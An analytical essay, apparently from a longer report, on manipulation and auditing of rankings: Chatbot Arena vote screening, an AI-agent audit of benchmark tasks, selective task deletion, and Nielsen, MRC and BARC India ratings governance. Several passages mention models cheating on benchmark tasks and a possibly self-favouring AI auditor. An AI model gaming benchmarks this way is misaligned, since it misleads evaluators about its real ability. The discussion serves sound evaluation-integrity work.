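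Screening also lets the operator alter the ranking, since deleting five well-chosen votes can change the leader. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues altered up to 30 votes at random, the order of the models barely changed. A screening rule chosen without checking its effect on the ranking is therefore fairly safe, unless it removes one kind of voter. But an operator who checks the effect of each deletion first could pick five votes that change the leader and hide their deletion among hundreds of legitimate ones.

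Some rankings are more robust. In a dataset of votes on models that build websites, changing the leader required deleting 179 of the 10,501 votes. Readers can learn little from the total number of deleted votes alone, so an operator should also publish the rule for deleting votes and the ranking before and after applying it.

### An automated audit of benchmark tasks

Benchmarks need cleaning too, because many contain faulty tasks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, May 2026) reports an audit of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. An AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 read each task's instructions, files and scoring method, and looked for unclear instructions, a faulty test environment or unfair scoring.

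The agent had to imagine giving the instructions to five experienced developers and judge whether most could write a solution that would pass the tests. It rated a fault as minor if an expert could work around it and major if no amount of expertise would help. Difficulty alone did not count as a fault. The agent also had to cite the files that supported each finding.

It reported major faults in 25.7% of tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The rate of major faults was lowest in mathematics, at 13.2%, and highest in safety and alignment, at 42.2%. One question in MMMU-Pro, a test with images, asks what kind of building a painting was made for. The answer key says a royal palace, but the painting is a fresco by Fra Angelico in a Florentine convent, so a model that recognises the painting loses the point.

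For eight benchmarks, the agent also read transcripts, the full records of what models did during the test. This raised the share of tasks it rated as having a major fault by about 8.5 percentage points. On average, the agent had found only 53% of the tasks it rated this way when it read them without transcripts. Transcripts can show that a program fails to start or that a website has changed since the task was written. They can also show that a model cheated, which the task files alone can't.

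Wang and colleagues had experts check a sample of the findings by hand:

| Findings checked | Number | Correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major faults in 12 well-known benchmarks, without transcripts | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor faults in the same benchmarks, without transcripts | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major faults in SWE-bench Verified, with transcripts | 25 | 92% | 96% |

These rates are far better than the 17% for flagged panel homes, largely because faulty tasks are much more common than bribed homes. If a fifth of tasks were faulty, a test as accurate as the panel test in the earlier example would be right about 96% of the time when it flagged one. However, the samples are small. The 73% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, and the experts checked few of the less famous benchmarks.

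To see what the audit missed, the researchers compared its findings with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed independently. An audit that included transcripts found 14 of the 21 problems the maintainers had fixed, and came close on three more. It also found some real faults that the maintainers had not addressed. At about 60 cents per task, a team could audit a 500-task benchmark for about $300 and have its experts focus on the flagged tasks.

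### How rankings moved

On SWE-bench Verified, removing every task with a major or minor fault raised the top system's score from 79.2% to 90.8%. The top three systems kept their places, but one system rose from 15th to 7th and another fell from 5th to 13th. Removing only the tasks with major faults raised scores by about five points, and most systems moved by two places or fewer.

The Terminal-Bench 2 rankings changed more. Removing every flagged task left the leader in first place but moved one system up from seventh to second and another down from fifth to 12th.

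Removing tasks that most models fail will always raise the average, so the higher scores don't show that the models are better than people thought. The large rank changes on SWE-bench Verified also look smaller when measured in points. After the full cleaning, the systems in 4th to 15th place scored between 88.3% and 87.5%, a difference of at most four tasks. Removing the same number of randomly chosen tasks would show how much of the change in rank comes from near ties.

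The auditing agent could also be biased, because it was a Claude model and Claude models compete on these benchmarks. It might report a fault wherever a model like itself would fail. Wang and colleagues checked a related problem, whether the agent flagged tasks simply because the transcripts showed a model failing them. It also flagged many tasks that models had passed, so failure can't be the whole explanation. Having models from several developers audit the same tasks would be a better test of bias.

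### Deleting tasks after the results are known

Wang and colleagues warn that someone could inflate a score by leaving out only some of the flagged tasks. Suppose a model solves 400 of 500 tasks. An audit flags 100 tasks, of which the model solved 60 and failed 40:

| Tasks removed | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 / 500 | 80% |
| All 100 flagged tasks | 340 / 400 | 85% |
| Only the 40 flagged tasks that the model failed | 400 / 460 | 87% |

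An audit finding supports each of the 40 deletions, so a reader who checks them one by one may miss the manipulation, which lies in keeping the other 60. A developer should therefore not choose which tasks to drop from its own results. Ideally, the benchmark's operator decides which tasks to drop before testing any model and applies that decision to all of them. Some faults appear only in transcripts, after testing, but reviewers can judge them without knowing which model produced the transcript or whether the deletion would help it.

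Evaluators face the same choice with individual runs. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on four and fails 36. It scores 64% if evaluators overlook the cheating, 62.5% if they discard the four runs, and 60% if they count those runs as failures. Discarding the runs rewards the model for cheating on tasks it would probably have failed.

Crashed runs are harder to deal with, because a crash may have nothing to do with the model. If an evaluator labels a tenth of the failures as crashes and reruns them, a model with a true success rate of 60% will score 62.4% on average. Software should therefore identify crashes by a rule that is written in advance and applied to every model.

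An evaluator needs to keep the original transcripts and scores, including those it removed, so that others can check these decisions. For each deletion, the log should state the rule, the evidence, the time, who made and approved the decision, and whether they had seen the results. It should also give every model's score with and without the deleted material. Wang and colleagues published their findings with the supporting evidence and reported scores under stated exclusion rules instead of offering a single cleaned leaderboard. Evaluators should keep such records for as long as anyone cites the score, which for a well-known benchmark may be much longer than TRAI's one year.

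## Industry auditing of ratings in the United States

A log of deleted data is useful only if someone outside the ratings company reads it. In the United States, accountants working for an industry council have audited ratings companies since the 1960s. Broadcasters set up the council while Congress was investigating the ratings business and threatening to regulate it.

### What investigators found in the 1960s

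The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American law against deceptive business practices, acted first. In December 1962 it reached settlements, called consent orders, with Nielsen, Pulse and the American Research Bureau (later Arbitron). The companies admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to stop claiming that their figures were 100% accurate, according to Broadcasting's *Ratings majors sign FTC consent order* (1963).

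The FTC alleged that Nielsen and Pulse had presented programme ratings as accurate to a tenth of a percentage point. Sampling error alone makes that implausible. In a random sample of 1,000 homes, the estimate for a programme with a true rating of 20% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points.

Broadcasting's *There may be two ways of listening* (1963) lists more specific complaints. Pulse allegedly raised its count of sets in use by 20% for morning programmes and 40% for later ones, without research to justify either increase. An evening count of 30% of homes would have become 42%. Nielsen presented its radio audience figures as complete but didn't measure portable radios. Neither Nielsen nor the American Research Bureau disclosed how many people had refused to take part, so customers couldn't judge how much refusals might have biased the ratings.

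In March 1963 a House subcommittee under Oren Harris, a Democrat from Arkansas, opened public hearings, and it heard 30 days of testimony over the next year and a half. Time reported that one of the smaller companies to appear, Robert S. Conlan Associates of Kansas City, had sold about 500 reports in a year and advertised a staff of experienced verifiers and tabulators. Its president admitted that this staff was one woman, who also managed the office and kept the books. The company couldn't produce its records, and it sold three-quarters of its surveys before carrying them out, by telling stations that they had ranked first.

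Videodex, a New York company, said it based its ratings on thousands of viewers' diaries, but it couldn't show investigators any of them. It claimed to store current diaries in a warehouse whose staff thought the account had been dormant since 1956.

Neither company was typical of the business. Nielsen collected 90% of the money spent on national ratings, according to Time, and nobody showed that it had invented data. A committee of statisticians had told Harris in 1961 that the seven services it studied seemed to estimate ratings "fairly well on the average", though it was less confident about local ratings. The worst fraud came from small local companies. The main complaint against the large ones was that they claimed too much precision and disclosed too little.

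### Why Congress left it to the industry

Some critics wanted the government to take over broadcast ratings. In 1959 the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool had proposed that it finance and oversee all of them. Harris's subcommittee rejected regulation by statute in its final report of January 1966, arguing that it would burden the government and probably achieve no more than effective industry self-regulation. The subcommittee expected the FTC to keep acting against deception and congressional committees to monitor the industry.

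Harris had little faith in broadcasters' goodwill. He said they were "bound to ratings with chains of gold" (quoted in Buzzard, 1990, *Chains of Gold*), and during the hearings he warned the industry that "our patience can run out" (Broadcasting, 1963). In its report, the subcommittee credited its own investigation with most, if not all, of the recent improvements in ratings. The timing supports this claim, although the subcommittee had an interest in making it. Broadcasters and advertisers had each planned tests of the ratings in the 1950s, but neither plan produced a study, according to Beville. In May 1963, less than three months after the hearings opened, the National Association of Broadcasters had a proposal for auditing every ratings service.

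The association created the Broadcast Rating Council, which later became the Media Rating Council (MRC). The council issued its first minimum standards in March 1964. Television Digest (1963) reported that Nielsen had wanted audits without accreditation, but Nielsen eventually applied for both. By May 1964 the council had certified that Nielsen and three other companies met its preliminary requirements, according to Broadcasting (1964).

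The industry resisted at least one reform, a proposal by Harris's staff that services publish each rating as a range. Television Digest (1963) reported that the council was "basically against" the idea. In the example above, a programme with a 20% rating would have appeared as roughly 17.5–22.5%. A range makes the uncertainty hard to overlook but is awkward to use when setting a price.

The plan also carried an antitrust risk, because competing networks would decide together which suppliers to approve, and competitors who jointly shut out a supplier can break the law. In July 1964 the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division wrote to the broadcasters' association that the department had reviewed the proposed procedures and found no antitrust violation, according to the MRC's testimony in the Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 1372, the FAIR Ratings Act* (2005). The letter gave only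 the department's view of this particular plan and didn't stop anyone else from suing. The plan was also voluntary, and when senators later proposed making accreditation compulsory, the MRC's director, George Ivie, warned that this raised new antitrust questions.

### How a service gets accredited

A ratings company seeking accreditation must disclose its methods, follow the MRC's minimum standards and accept an annual audit. The standards cover conduct as well as statistics. The 1964 version, printed in Sponsor (1964), required a company to protect the identity of people who had been promised anonymity, but let auditors see their names. The company also had to state how it chose its sample and when it substituted one home for another.

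The auditors come from an accounting firm, which in 2005 was Ernst & Young. It kept a team that worked only on ratings. The auditors examine how the ratings company recruits homes, whether its meters work and how it edits and weights the data. Their reports usually ran to 150–300 pages. Beville thought the main benefit was that staff work more carefully when an auditor may check the results. In 2015 Nielsen said that a Tampa radio host had paid one of its panel members. If that is true, Beville was too optimistic when he wrote that the council's monitoring had "virtually eliminated" opportunities for tampering.

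The company being audited can add its comments to the report. A committee of MRC members then discusses the report with the auditors and votes on a recommendation, and the full board makes the final decision. Each member organisation has a seat on the board. The members are mostly broadcasters, other media companies and advertising agencies, and ratings companies can't join. Members must attend most of a detailed review before they can vote. A member with a "vested interest" in a decision can take part in the discussion but not the vote. The MRC must interpret that term narrowly, since almost every broadcaster's income depends on the ratings.

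The audited company pays for the audit but pays no other fee to the MRC, which is funded by its members' dues. In 2005 about 95 members paid $10,500 each, or roughly $1 million in total. This keeps the MRC from depending on the companies it judges, though those companies' customers probably bear the cost of the audits. Broadcasting (1964) reported that ratings companies were expected to pass the cost on to subscribers, and that advertising agencies complained that stations should pay it. Auditing all four major services was then expected to cost less than $200,000 a year. An audit of one large operation can now cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to PPC Land, which is a bigger obstacle for a new company than for Nielsen.

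If a service does not meet its standards, the MRC can refuse accreditation or grant it on condition that the company carries out a plan to fix the problems. It can also suspend or withdraw accreditation after a formal hearing. The company then loses the right to put the MRC's logo on its ratings, but it can still sell them.

### Nielsen's local meters and the 2005 hearing

Nielsen introduced people meters in the largest local markets to replace a combination of simpler meters and paper diaries. Boston was the first of these markets, and the Media Rating Council refused accreditation there after an audit in 2001–02. Nielsen kept selling the ratings without accreditation, but most local broadcasters didn't use them. It fixed the faults and won accreditation about nine months after the first audit.

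In the next six cities, it started selling the new ratings without accreditation:

| City | Sales began | MRC's decision |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 3 June 2004 | Refused in May and August 2004, conditional accreditation in October |
| Los Angeles | 8 July 2004 | Conditional accreditation in August 2004 |
| Chicago | 5 August 2004 | Conditional accreditation in October 2004 |
| San Francisco | 30 September 2004 | Conditional accreditation in March 2005, full in May |
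| Philadelphia and Washington | 30 June 2005 | Audit unfinished a month later |

In New York, the auditors found that Nielsen had recorded some families' race or origin incorrectly. Too many homes also failed to supply usable data, and this problem affected some groups more than others. The dispute became political because such faults can lower the ratings of programmes with Black or Hispanic audiences.

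Senator Conrad Burns, a Montana Republican, introduced a bill to make accreditation compulsory, and the Senate Commerce Committee heard witnesses in July 2005. Burns argued that Nielsen was "the only game in town", so customers who distrusted its ratings had nowhere else to go. Nielsen's treatment of a Hispanic service it ran in Los Angeles supported his argument. After the service twice failed to win accreditation, Nielsen withdrew it from the process and kept selling its ratings.

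Nielsen's chief executive, Susan Whiting, replied that mandatory accreditation would slow innovation "to a crawl", because a company would have to run a new service without income while MRC members debated it. The record in Boston and New York suggests delays of five to nine months after a first refusal. Nielsen could have afforded such a delay, but a new competitor might not have, so the rule could have protected the monopoly that worried Burns.

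Kathy Crawford, who bought local advertising for the agency MindShare, objected to who would vote. A few broadcasting groups had four or five votes each because they owned several networks and stations. She said that MRC members who complained about missing data from the new meters had regularly accredited the old diary system, where the problem was worse, and she suggested that they preferred it because it gave them higher ratings. Their complaints could still be valid even if they were self-interested, and the audit had found real faults in New York. But the MRC had also found that the old New York service was getting worse, so refusing the new one didn't guarantee more accurate ratings.

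Ivie proposed a compromise in which the MRC wanted Nielsen to have every new service audited before launch and to disclose how the change would affect ratings, but did not want a general ban on services that failed the audit. Buyers would at least have known about a service's faults before using its figures. At the hearing, Nielsen agreed not to launch another commercial service without an audit. It also accepted a proposed voluntary code in principle. The bill never became law.

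### The pandemic undercount

The most serious test of industry auditing was a fault in Nielsen's ratings service, which was already accredited. Nielsen said that 9,400 of its 41,000 panel homes, or 23%, had misreported viewing between February 2020 and February 2021. It had stopped sending staff into homes during the pandemic, so technicians couldn't repair faulty meters or connect meters to new televisions, and Nielsen couldn't replace panel homes as usual. When a meter misses viewing, the television appears to be off, so keeping homes with broken meters in the panel lowers the ratings.

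The networks complained through their trade group, the Video Advertising Bureau. They found it implausible that people were watching less television while stuck at home. The networks had an interest in higher figures, but in May 2021 the MRC also concluded that Nielsen had been undercounting. According to PPC Land, the undercount was 2–6% for adults aged 18 to 49.

The two sets of figures are consistent. If a fraction d of homes has faulty meters that miss a fraction m of their viewing, the measured total is too low by a fraction d × m. With d = 0.23, an undercount of 2–6% means the faulty meters missed between 9% and 26% of viewing in the affected homes. This check is rough because the 9,400 homes may not all have had faulty meters at the same time.

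An undercount of this size costs networks money because they often guarantee advertisers a certain audience. If a network promises 100 million views and delivers them, but Nielsen counts only 96 million, the network may have to provide another 4 million for free. According to PPC Land, the Video Advertising Bureau valued each rating point of undercounting at about $39 million in revenue.

Nielsen asked for a pause in its national accreditation in August 2021. On 1 September, the MRC voted to suspend accreditation of both its national and its local services. S&P Global (2021) reported that Nielsen had by then acknowledged another bias, caused by leaving out homes that watched programmes over the internet but had neither pay television nor an antenna. Nielsen regained accreditation in April 2023, but only for its national ratings, according to AdExchanger's *Nielsen Wins Back Its Accreditation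 For National TV Ratings*.

Networks and agencies had meanwhile promised to start trading on other companies' figures. Some did, and according to Marketing Dive, several rivals became stronger competitors. But most national advertising continued to trade on Nielsen's ratings throughout the nineteen-month suspension. Contracts, sales software and comparisons with earlier years depended on them, and a network couldn't switch unless its buyers agreed. Buyers also had less reason to hurry, since an undercount meant they reached some viewers without paying for them.

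The suspension still helped rivals find customers, and Nielsen worked to regain its accreditation, which suggests that the MRC's approval had some value.

### Accredited, with known faults

Axios' *Nielsen gains accreditation for Big Data + Panel* (2025) reported that the MRC accredited Nielsen's new national service in January 2025. The service combines the panel with data from set-top boxes and smart televisions. The device data covers far more homes than the panel but doesn't show who is in the room, so Nielsen uses a statistical model to estimate the viewers' age and sex.

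Problems appeared within months. In the first half of 2025, the measured audience aged 25 to 54 was more than 10% smaller on average than a year earlier, according to the Media Rating Council's *MRC Releases Update on the MRC-Accredited Nielsen National Big Data + Panel* (2026). Some of the fall may have been real, but the MRC also found that the panel had too few people from some groups, such as Spanish-speaking homes. In September 2025 it told Nielsen that keeping its accreditation depended on four improvements:

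- an independent source for estimates of what viewing equipment homes have
- a better model of who is watching
- simpler weighting with less random error
- a more representative panel

Nielsen adopted the independent source in February 2026 and made progress on the panel. It planned to change the model and the weighting in April, but customers asked for more time to study the effects, so Nielsen postponed both until 31 August. The Media Rating Council (MRC) considered the delay reasonable, and Nielsen's accreditation was unchanged in late May, according to the council's *MRC Releases Nielsen National Big Data + Panel May 2026 Status Update* (2026). The MRC planned no further public updates unless its audits made one necessary.

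Nearly a year would therefore pass between the MRC's demand and the last repairs, and in the meantime advertising would be priced on the disputed figures. This was still better than in 2004, because this time Nielsen had to estimate the effect of the changes before making them. A sudden correction can also hurt customers with contracts based on the old method.

The public learned of the four demands about six months after Nielsen did. MRC members could follow the audit because they had signed confidentiality agreements, but a small advertiser outside the MRC could see only that the service was accredited. The MRC keeps audit reports confidential because they describe a company's proprietary methods, and a company may be less open with auditors if its rivals can read the reports. In 2004, after details of an audit apparently leaked to the Los Angeles Times, the MRC tightened its rules on who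 could see them.

Those are good reasons to keep a 300-page report private, but not to withhold its main findings. The March 2026 statement described the four faults in a page and a half without revealing how Nielsen's software works. The MRC could publish a similar summary after every audit if it made consent to publication a condition of accreditation.

### A rival joint industry committee

In January 2023, while Nielsen was still suspended, several large American media companies, including NBCUniversal, Paramount and Fox, set up a joint industry committee. Large advertising agencies joined them. In many countries, such a committee commissions a single ratings service for the whole market, but the American one certifies competing services as fit for buying and selling advertising.

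PPC Land describes the two bodies as complementary, because the MRC accredits a service's methods and the committee decides whether the service is ready for use in trade. But they can disagree. In 2024 the committee certified three of Nielsen's competitors, Comscore, iSpot and VideoAmp. Comscore won MRC accreditation for its national and local ratings that March, but VideoAmp's national ratings were not accredited. Nielsen declined to take part in the first round.

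The committee's supporters could argue that the MRC had spent decades auditing Nielsen without giving buyers an alternative. Even a service with sound methods can be useless for buying and selling ads if it delivers its figures late or doesn't work with agencies' software. Critics objected that media companies, which profit from higher ratings, had founded the committee. Agencies' votes reduce this problem but don't replace an audit, since an agency can test whether the figures arrive on time without knowing whether the homes they come from exist.

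Having several certified services also lets sellers choose which figure to quote. Suppose three services are equally good and each has an independent random error of 3%. The highest of their three figures will be about 2.5% too high on average, by the same calculation as for the best of three private versions on Chatbot Arena. An advertiser can avoid paying for that error by naming one service in the contract before the programme airs.

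## Industry ownership and state licensing of ratings in India

India's joint industry committee, BARC India, produces ratings itself, unlike the American committee, which certifies competing ratings services. Broadcasters, advertisers and advertising agencies jointly own BARC India. Sellers of airtime benefit when ratings are too high and buyers benefit when they are too low, so joint control should make it hard to distort ratings in either direction.

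Industry ownership works only if neither side can outvote the other. In France no group has a majority, as TRAI noted in its 2020 recommendations, and Israel's committee also includes the regulator and the state broadcaster. Britain's Barb hires research companies to run its panel, so the people who set the rules are separate from those who visit the homes. TRAI found that BARC India fell short on both balanced voting and the separation of these roles.

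### Why India gave ratings to the industry

Competing commercial companies first produced India's television ratings. INTAM began in 1994 and TAM in 1998, and they merged in 2001. A rival, aMap, started selling ratings in 2007. TAM had about 7,000 metered homes and aMap about 6,000, all in cities of more than 100,000 people, so neither measured rural viewing.

Doubts about these ratings led the government to ask TRAI for advice in 2008. After a long consultation, TRAI recommended that the industry regulate itself through a new body, BARC (TRAI, 2024). The recommendation had no effect for several years. Meanwhile aMap closed, leaving TAM as the only commercial service by 2012, when NDTV accused TAM's staff of taking bribes.

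TRAI backed an industry body again in 2013, and the government's guidelines of January 2014 required ratings agencies to register. TAM didn't register and stopped publishing ratings. The industry's own body, BARC India, took over the ratings, but TAM, the company the industry had complained about, still helped collect the data. The two set up a joint company, Meterology Data, to manage the panel homes, with BARC India holding 51% and TAM India 49%. TAM's old meters went into homes that BARC India had selected.

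### Who owned BARC India

Officially, the Indian Broadcasting Foundation, an association of broadcasters, owned 60% of BARC India, and the associations of advertisers and of advertising agencies owned 20% each. In 2020 TRAI reported that the Foundation held all the shares. *BARC blackout* (exchange4media, 2026) still gives the split as 60:20:20, so either some shares have been transferred since TRAI's report or the official description is still being used despite it.

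For everyday decisions, the difference between owning 60% and 100% of the shares is small. A 60% owner already wins any vote that needs a simple majority, and major broadcasters had six of the ten board seats. But Indian company law requires three-quarters of the votes cast to change a company's constitution, so broadcasters with 60% would need support from one of the other two groups, which they would not need if they owned all the shares.

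Broadcasters told TRAI that they had built the television market, that ratings affected them directly, and that changing the shareholdings could affect how much money the owners put in. The meters do need funding, but one group can pay more than the others without having more votes on how viewing is counted. TRAI proposed giving the three associations equal votes regardless of their shares and making at least half the board independent.

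On a board of twelve, each association would then have two seats, and the broadcasters' share of the votes would fall from 60% to 17%. TRAI wanted the independent members to include a statistician, an expert on measurement technology and two representatives of the government or regulator. Those two would be independent of the industry, but they would have as many votes as the broadcasters, and the body they would help govern rates channels that report on the government.

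### One body for every step

BARC India also wrote the measurement rules, processed the data, published the ratings and controlled the company that collected the data. If the same managers write an outlier rule, apply it and approve the result, nobody outside their chain of command can tell when they bend it.

TRAI proposed to divide the work:

- Several companies would compete to collect data, and BARC India would keep Meterology Data at arm's length.
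- One unit of BARC India would set the method, validate the data, arrange audits and publish the ratings.
- A second unit would process the data, handle the watermarks and manage the collecting companies.

Once other agencies could produce ratings, BARC India would stop measuring audiences and only set methods, arrange audits and publish the ratings. TRAI thought ratings that combined data from several collectors might be more credible than those from one agency that did everything.

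Separating two units within one company is a weak safeguard because both report to the same chief executive. Investigators later accused two successive chief executives, Partho Dasgupta and Sunil Lulla, of involvement in changing ratings. Having separate companies collect the data would have protected better against tampering in the homes, but neither reform would have stopped a chief executive from altering the combined data just before publication. An outside auditor with the original data could have detected such changes.

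### News ratings stop for seventeen months

TRAI made these proposals in April 2020, about six months before the Mumbai police alleged that channels had bribed panel homes. In October, BARC India suspended ratings for twelve weeks, but only for news channels. It extended the suspension in January 2021, as Pinto reported in *BARC may extend news ratings blackout by three months*.

In January 2022 the broadcasting ministry told BARC India to resume news ratings immediately and to release the previous three months of news data in monthly form. The ministry said that BARC India had revised its procedures and oversight and "initiated changes in governance structure", according to Business Standard's *I&B ministry asks BARC to release news ratings with immediate effect*. Regular news ratings returned in March as four-week averages. The ministry applied the same averaging to small genres, which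 the bribery allegations had not involved, according to *Barc to resume news genre ratings with immediate effect*. The ministry also appointed a working group on set-top-box data, led by the chief executive of Prasar Bharati, the state broadcaster, whose own channels are rated.

The ministry was evidently satisfied with the new procedures, but nobody had established which channels had cheated, and no court ever did. While the suspension lasted, it removed the reason to bribe households on behalf of news channels, but it did nothing about bribery for entertainment channels. Governance had also changed less than the ministry had suggested, since the board's make-up was in dispute again four years later.

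### What the 2026 policy requires

The government replaced the 2014 guidelines on 27 March 2026. The new policy, by the Ministry of Information & Broadcasting, is much more detailed about the panel, and it allows any number of ratings agencies. Six weeks later the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2026) amended it, and every change made compliance easier:

| | Policy of 27 March | After the order of 8 May |
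|---|---|---|
| Independent directors | At least 50% of the board | At least 33% |
| Metered homes | 80,000, then 10,000 more each year up to 120,000 | 80,000 |
| Time for an existing agency to reach 80,000 | 6 months | 9 months |
| Survey of television households | Every year | Every three years |
| Time for an existing agency to register | 30 days | 60 days |
| Size of the survey | At least ten times the number of metered homes | Unchanged |

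The change to the board matters most. If the remaining seats follow the 60:20:20 split, broadcasters have 30% of the votes when half the board is independent and 40% when a third is. Broadcasters and one other association together have 40% on the half-independent board, where they need independent members to win a vote, and 53% on the other, where they can win without them.

The policy bars directors with broadcasting or advertising businesses and limits common ownership between agencies and their customers, but an industry body like BARC India is exempt from these rules. BARC India's independent directors are therefore the main protection against its owners, and the May order weakened that protection.

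Some of the panel's protections are also weaker than they look. An agency must install 10% more meters than it needs and randomly choose which homes to count. With 88,000 meters for a sample of 80,000 homes, a bribed home still has a 91% chance of being counted, so a channel that wants eleven bribed homes in the sample has to bribe about twelve.

The rotation rule is better. An agency must replace a quarter of its homes every year, starting with the oldest. Once a panel has settled into this pattern, none of the homes on a stolen address list will still be in the panel after four years, whereas random replacement at the same rate would leave about 36% of them. The drawback is that a channel that recruits a home that has just joined the panel can expect to use it for the full four years.

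The agency must pay an independent auditor to examine the ratings system every year, and a ministry team must carry out its own statistical, technical and field audits at least as often. The ministry can order extra audits after complaints and can inspect an agency without notice. The agency also conducts internal audits every quarter. It must publish the independent auditor's report, which gives small advertisers more information than they get from the Media Rating Council in the United States.

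The ratings agency must also publish its method and the anonymised data behind the ratings. Outsiders could then recalculate a rating and find mistakes or unexplained deletions. But if the data show each home's viewing minute by minute, a briber could use them too. He could tell a family to switch between three named channels at set times one evening, look for that pattern in the published data, and then follow the home to check that the family was watching what he paid for. The policy doesn't specify how much detail to publish. Totals for groups of homes would be safer, but less useful for finding improper deletions.

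An agency's first violation within a year brings a one-month suspension of its ratings. The second brings a two-month suspension and a fine of Rs 2.5 million, the third a three-month suspension and a fine of Rs 7.5 million, and the fourth loss of registration. These penalties apply to ratings agencies, so the policy has no fine for a channel that bribes a household. Suspending an agency's ratings also harms the broadcasters and advertisers who rely on them, including those who did nothing wrong.

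### News first, then everything

The ministry had stopped news ratings before it issued the policy. On 6 March, under the old rules, it ordered BARC India to withhold them for four weeks or until further notice, citing "unwarranted sensationalism and speculative content" in coverage of the Israel-Iran conflict (ThePrint, 2026). On 6 May, following a letter of 31 March, it extended the suspension by another four weeks (Indian Broadcasting World, *MIB extends by 4 weeks ban on news channels’ TRP*, 2026).

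The ministry's stated concern was what the channels broadcast, not the accuracy of the ratings, which it used to put pressure on them. This has some logic, since a channel without a weekly score has less to gain from sensational coverage that week. But industry veterans told BestMediaInfo that the order was illogical, because channels earn millions of views online from the same material. The order also covered every news channel, so any channel that had reported the war soberly lost its evidence of an audience too.

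In June the ministry reportedly told BARC India not to charge news channels for ratings they weren't getting, according to *MIB asks BARC to waive fees as news ratings freeze continues*. On 1 July, exchange4media (2026) reported that BARC India had asked the ministry to withdraw the instruction.

That month the ministry stopped ratings for all channels until BARC India had registered under the new policy. BARC India had applied on 29 April, according to exchange4media's *Govt holds high-level meeting on BARC ratings*. The policy forbids an agency to publish until it complies, and its deadline is for registering, not for applying. Registration requires the ministry's approval and security clearance from the home ministry. An agency can therefore apply in good time and still have to stop publishing while officials process its application.

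BARC India stopped publishing ratings in 2026, but it had responded differently in a similar position when it launched in 2015. It released its first ratings on 29 April 2015, and within about a week the ministry asked it to withhold any more until it had registered. According to afaqs!'s *We will talk to MIB, but will continue to release ratings*, BARC India replied that it had applied, blamed the ministry for the delay and said it would carry on publishing. It received its registration three months later.

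On 31 July exchange4media reported that the ministry had conditionally approved a restart, but the ratings did not return. Officials met again on 20 August, and a main point of contention was landing pages, which the policy excludes from ratings. By then BARC India had tested software to remove landing-page viewing and opened a website where broadcasters could declare their placements. The meeting produced no immediate decision, according to exchange4media's *BARC ratings race against time* (2026).

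On 21 September, broadcasters publicly called for ratings to restart immediately. Deep (2026), in *Broadcasters set November deadline for BARC ratings restart*, reported that they were also discussing the future of BARC India. On 1 October, the head of Prasar Bharati said the ministry was still examining the matter, according to Hindustan Times' *BARC ratings suspension* (2026). Madhyamam reported that there were still no weekly ratings as of 22 November. By early December, the suspension had lasted five months, longer than the policy's penalty for a third violation, though the ministry had attributed it to a pending application rather than an offence.

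### Selling airtime without ratings

Kevin Vaz, who runs the broadcaster JioStar's entertainment business, complained in a speech that advertisers had no verifiable audience data in the festival season, when they most need reliable figures to plan campaigns (Business Standard, *M&E industry urges MIB to restore release of BARC audience ratings*, 2026). Broadcasters said the lack of data made their income harder to predict. exchange4media's *BARC faces up to ₹150 crore hit over six months* estimated that Rs 1,000–1,500 crore of television advertising was at risk.

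At 2019 levels, Indian television earned that much from advertising in 11 to 17 days, so if the estimate is roughly right, advertisers still bought most of the airtime. They could rely on past ratings and other data, and an established channel with a good record could probably charge close to its old price. A new channel, or one whose audience had grown since June, had no accepted way to prove the size of its audience. The suspension therefore favours channels that were ahead when it began, and this advantage grows the longer it lasts.

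BARC India is more exposed. News channels brought in about 10% of its revenue, and losing their fees cost it about Rs 7.5 crore a quarter, which implies total revenue of about Rs 300 crore a year. A loss of Rs 150 crore in six months would equal all of its revenue for that period. It still has to maintain its panel, which the policy requires to include 80,000 homes by late December.

### Owners, managers and ministers

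One argument against industry ownership is that broadcasters could outvote everyone else on how BARC India counted their audiences. Yet the evidence of altered ratings in 2017 and 2020 concerns executives, and it doesn't show that the owners ordered the changes. Rival broadcasters have opposite interests in any ranking, so the board would find it hard to agree to favour one of them. It could more easily agree on a rule that helped large channels and hurt small ones. This danger is more realistic because TRAI found that small and regional broadcasters had hardly any say on the technical committees.

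Government control brings a different problem. The ministry must approve an agency's key executives and all its directors, including independent directors. It can take over an agency's services or suspend them without notice for national security, war or emergency. It can also change the policy at any time and issue binding directions to agencies. The Quint (2026) argued that the policy opened the market while giving the government more control than it had under self-regulation.

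These powers matter most for news. The 2026 orders have not singled out any channel, which limits their use against a particular critic. But a news channel that depends on advertising now knows that coverage the ministry dislikes can cause the whole genre to lose its ratings, and its competitors may press it to be careful. The threat is weaker for a channel with a rich owner or another source of income.

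An industry body can distort ratings in secret for years, whereas a ministry's decision to stop them is public. That visibility is an advantage, but so far it hasn't brought the ratings back. India could keep the government's audits but limit its power to stop publication. In the United States, Nielsen kept publishing during the nineteen months it was without accreditation, so customers still had ratings, along with a warning about them. An Indian auditor could likewise attach a public warning to a disputed rating, and the ministry could be required to persuade a court before stopping an agency from publishing altogether.

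### Rival agencies

Supporters of competition told TRAI that a monopoly had no reason to improve and that a second set of ratings would make manipulation easy to detect. Opponents replied that the ratings would conflict, that each agency would have a smaller sample and that broadcasters would pay for several panels. They pointed to confusion in the Philippines, which had more than one measurement agency, and to the failure of aMap.

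Cost may determine whether new agencies enter the market. The government cut the minimum net worth of an agency from Rs 20 crore to Rs 5 crore, but executives estimate that a credible national system would cost more than Rs 1,000 crore, according to exchange4media's *TRP Licence Raj* (2026). That is over three years of BARC India's revenue, and the ministry can halt the business. TAM India and Chrome DM have nevertheless applied, Business Standard reported, citing The Economic Times. If TAM India still owns 49% of Meterology Data, it would compete with BARC India while sharing ownership of the company that runs BARC India's panel, and the two sets of ratings would be less independent than they appeared.

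Competition also lets broadcasters choose the agency whose ratings suit them. Two news channels could both advertise themselves as the most watched by quoting different agencies. A broadcaster can cancel its subscription to the agency that ranks it lowest, which gives agencies a reason to pick whichever defensible method favors their best customers. Cable, satellite and streaming companies may publish their own viewing data without registering, so there will be more figures to choose from even if no new agency succeeds.

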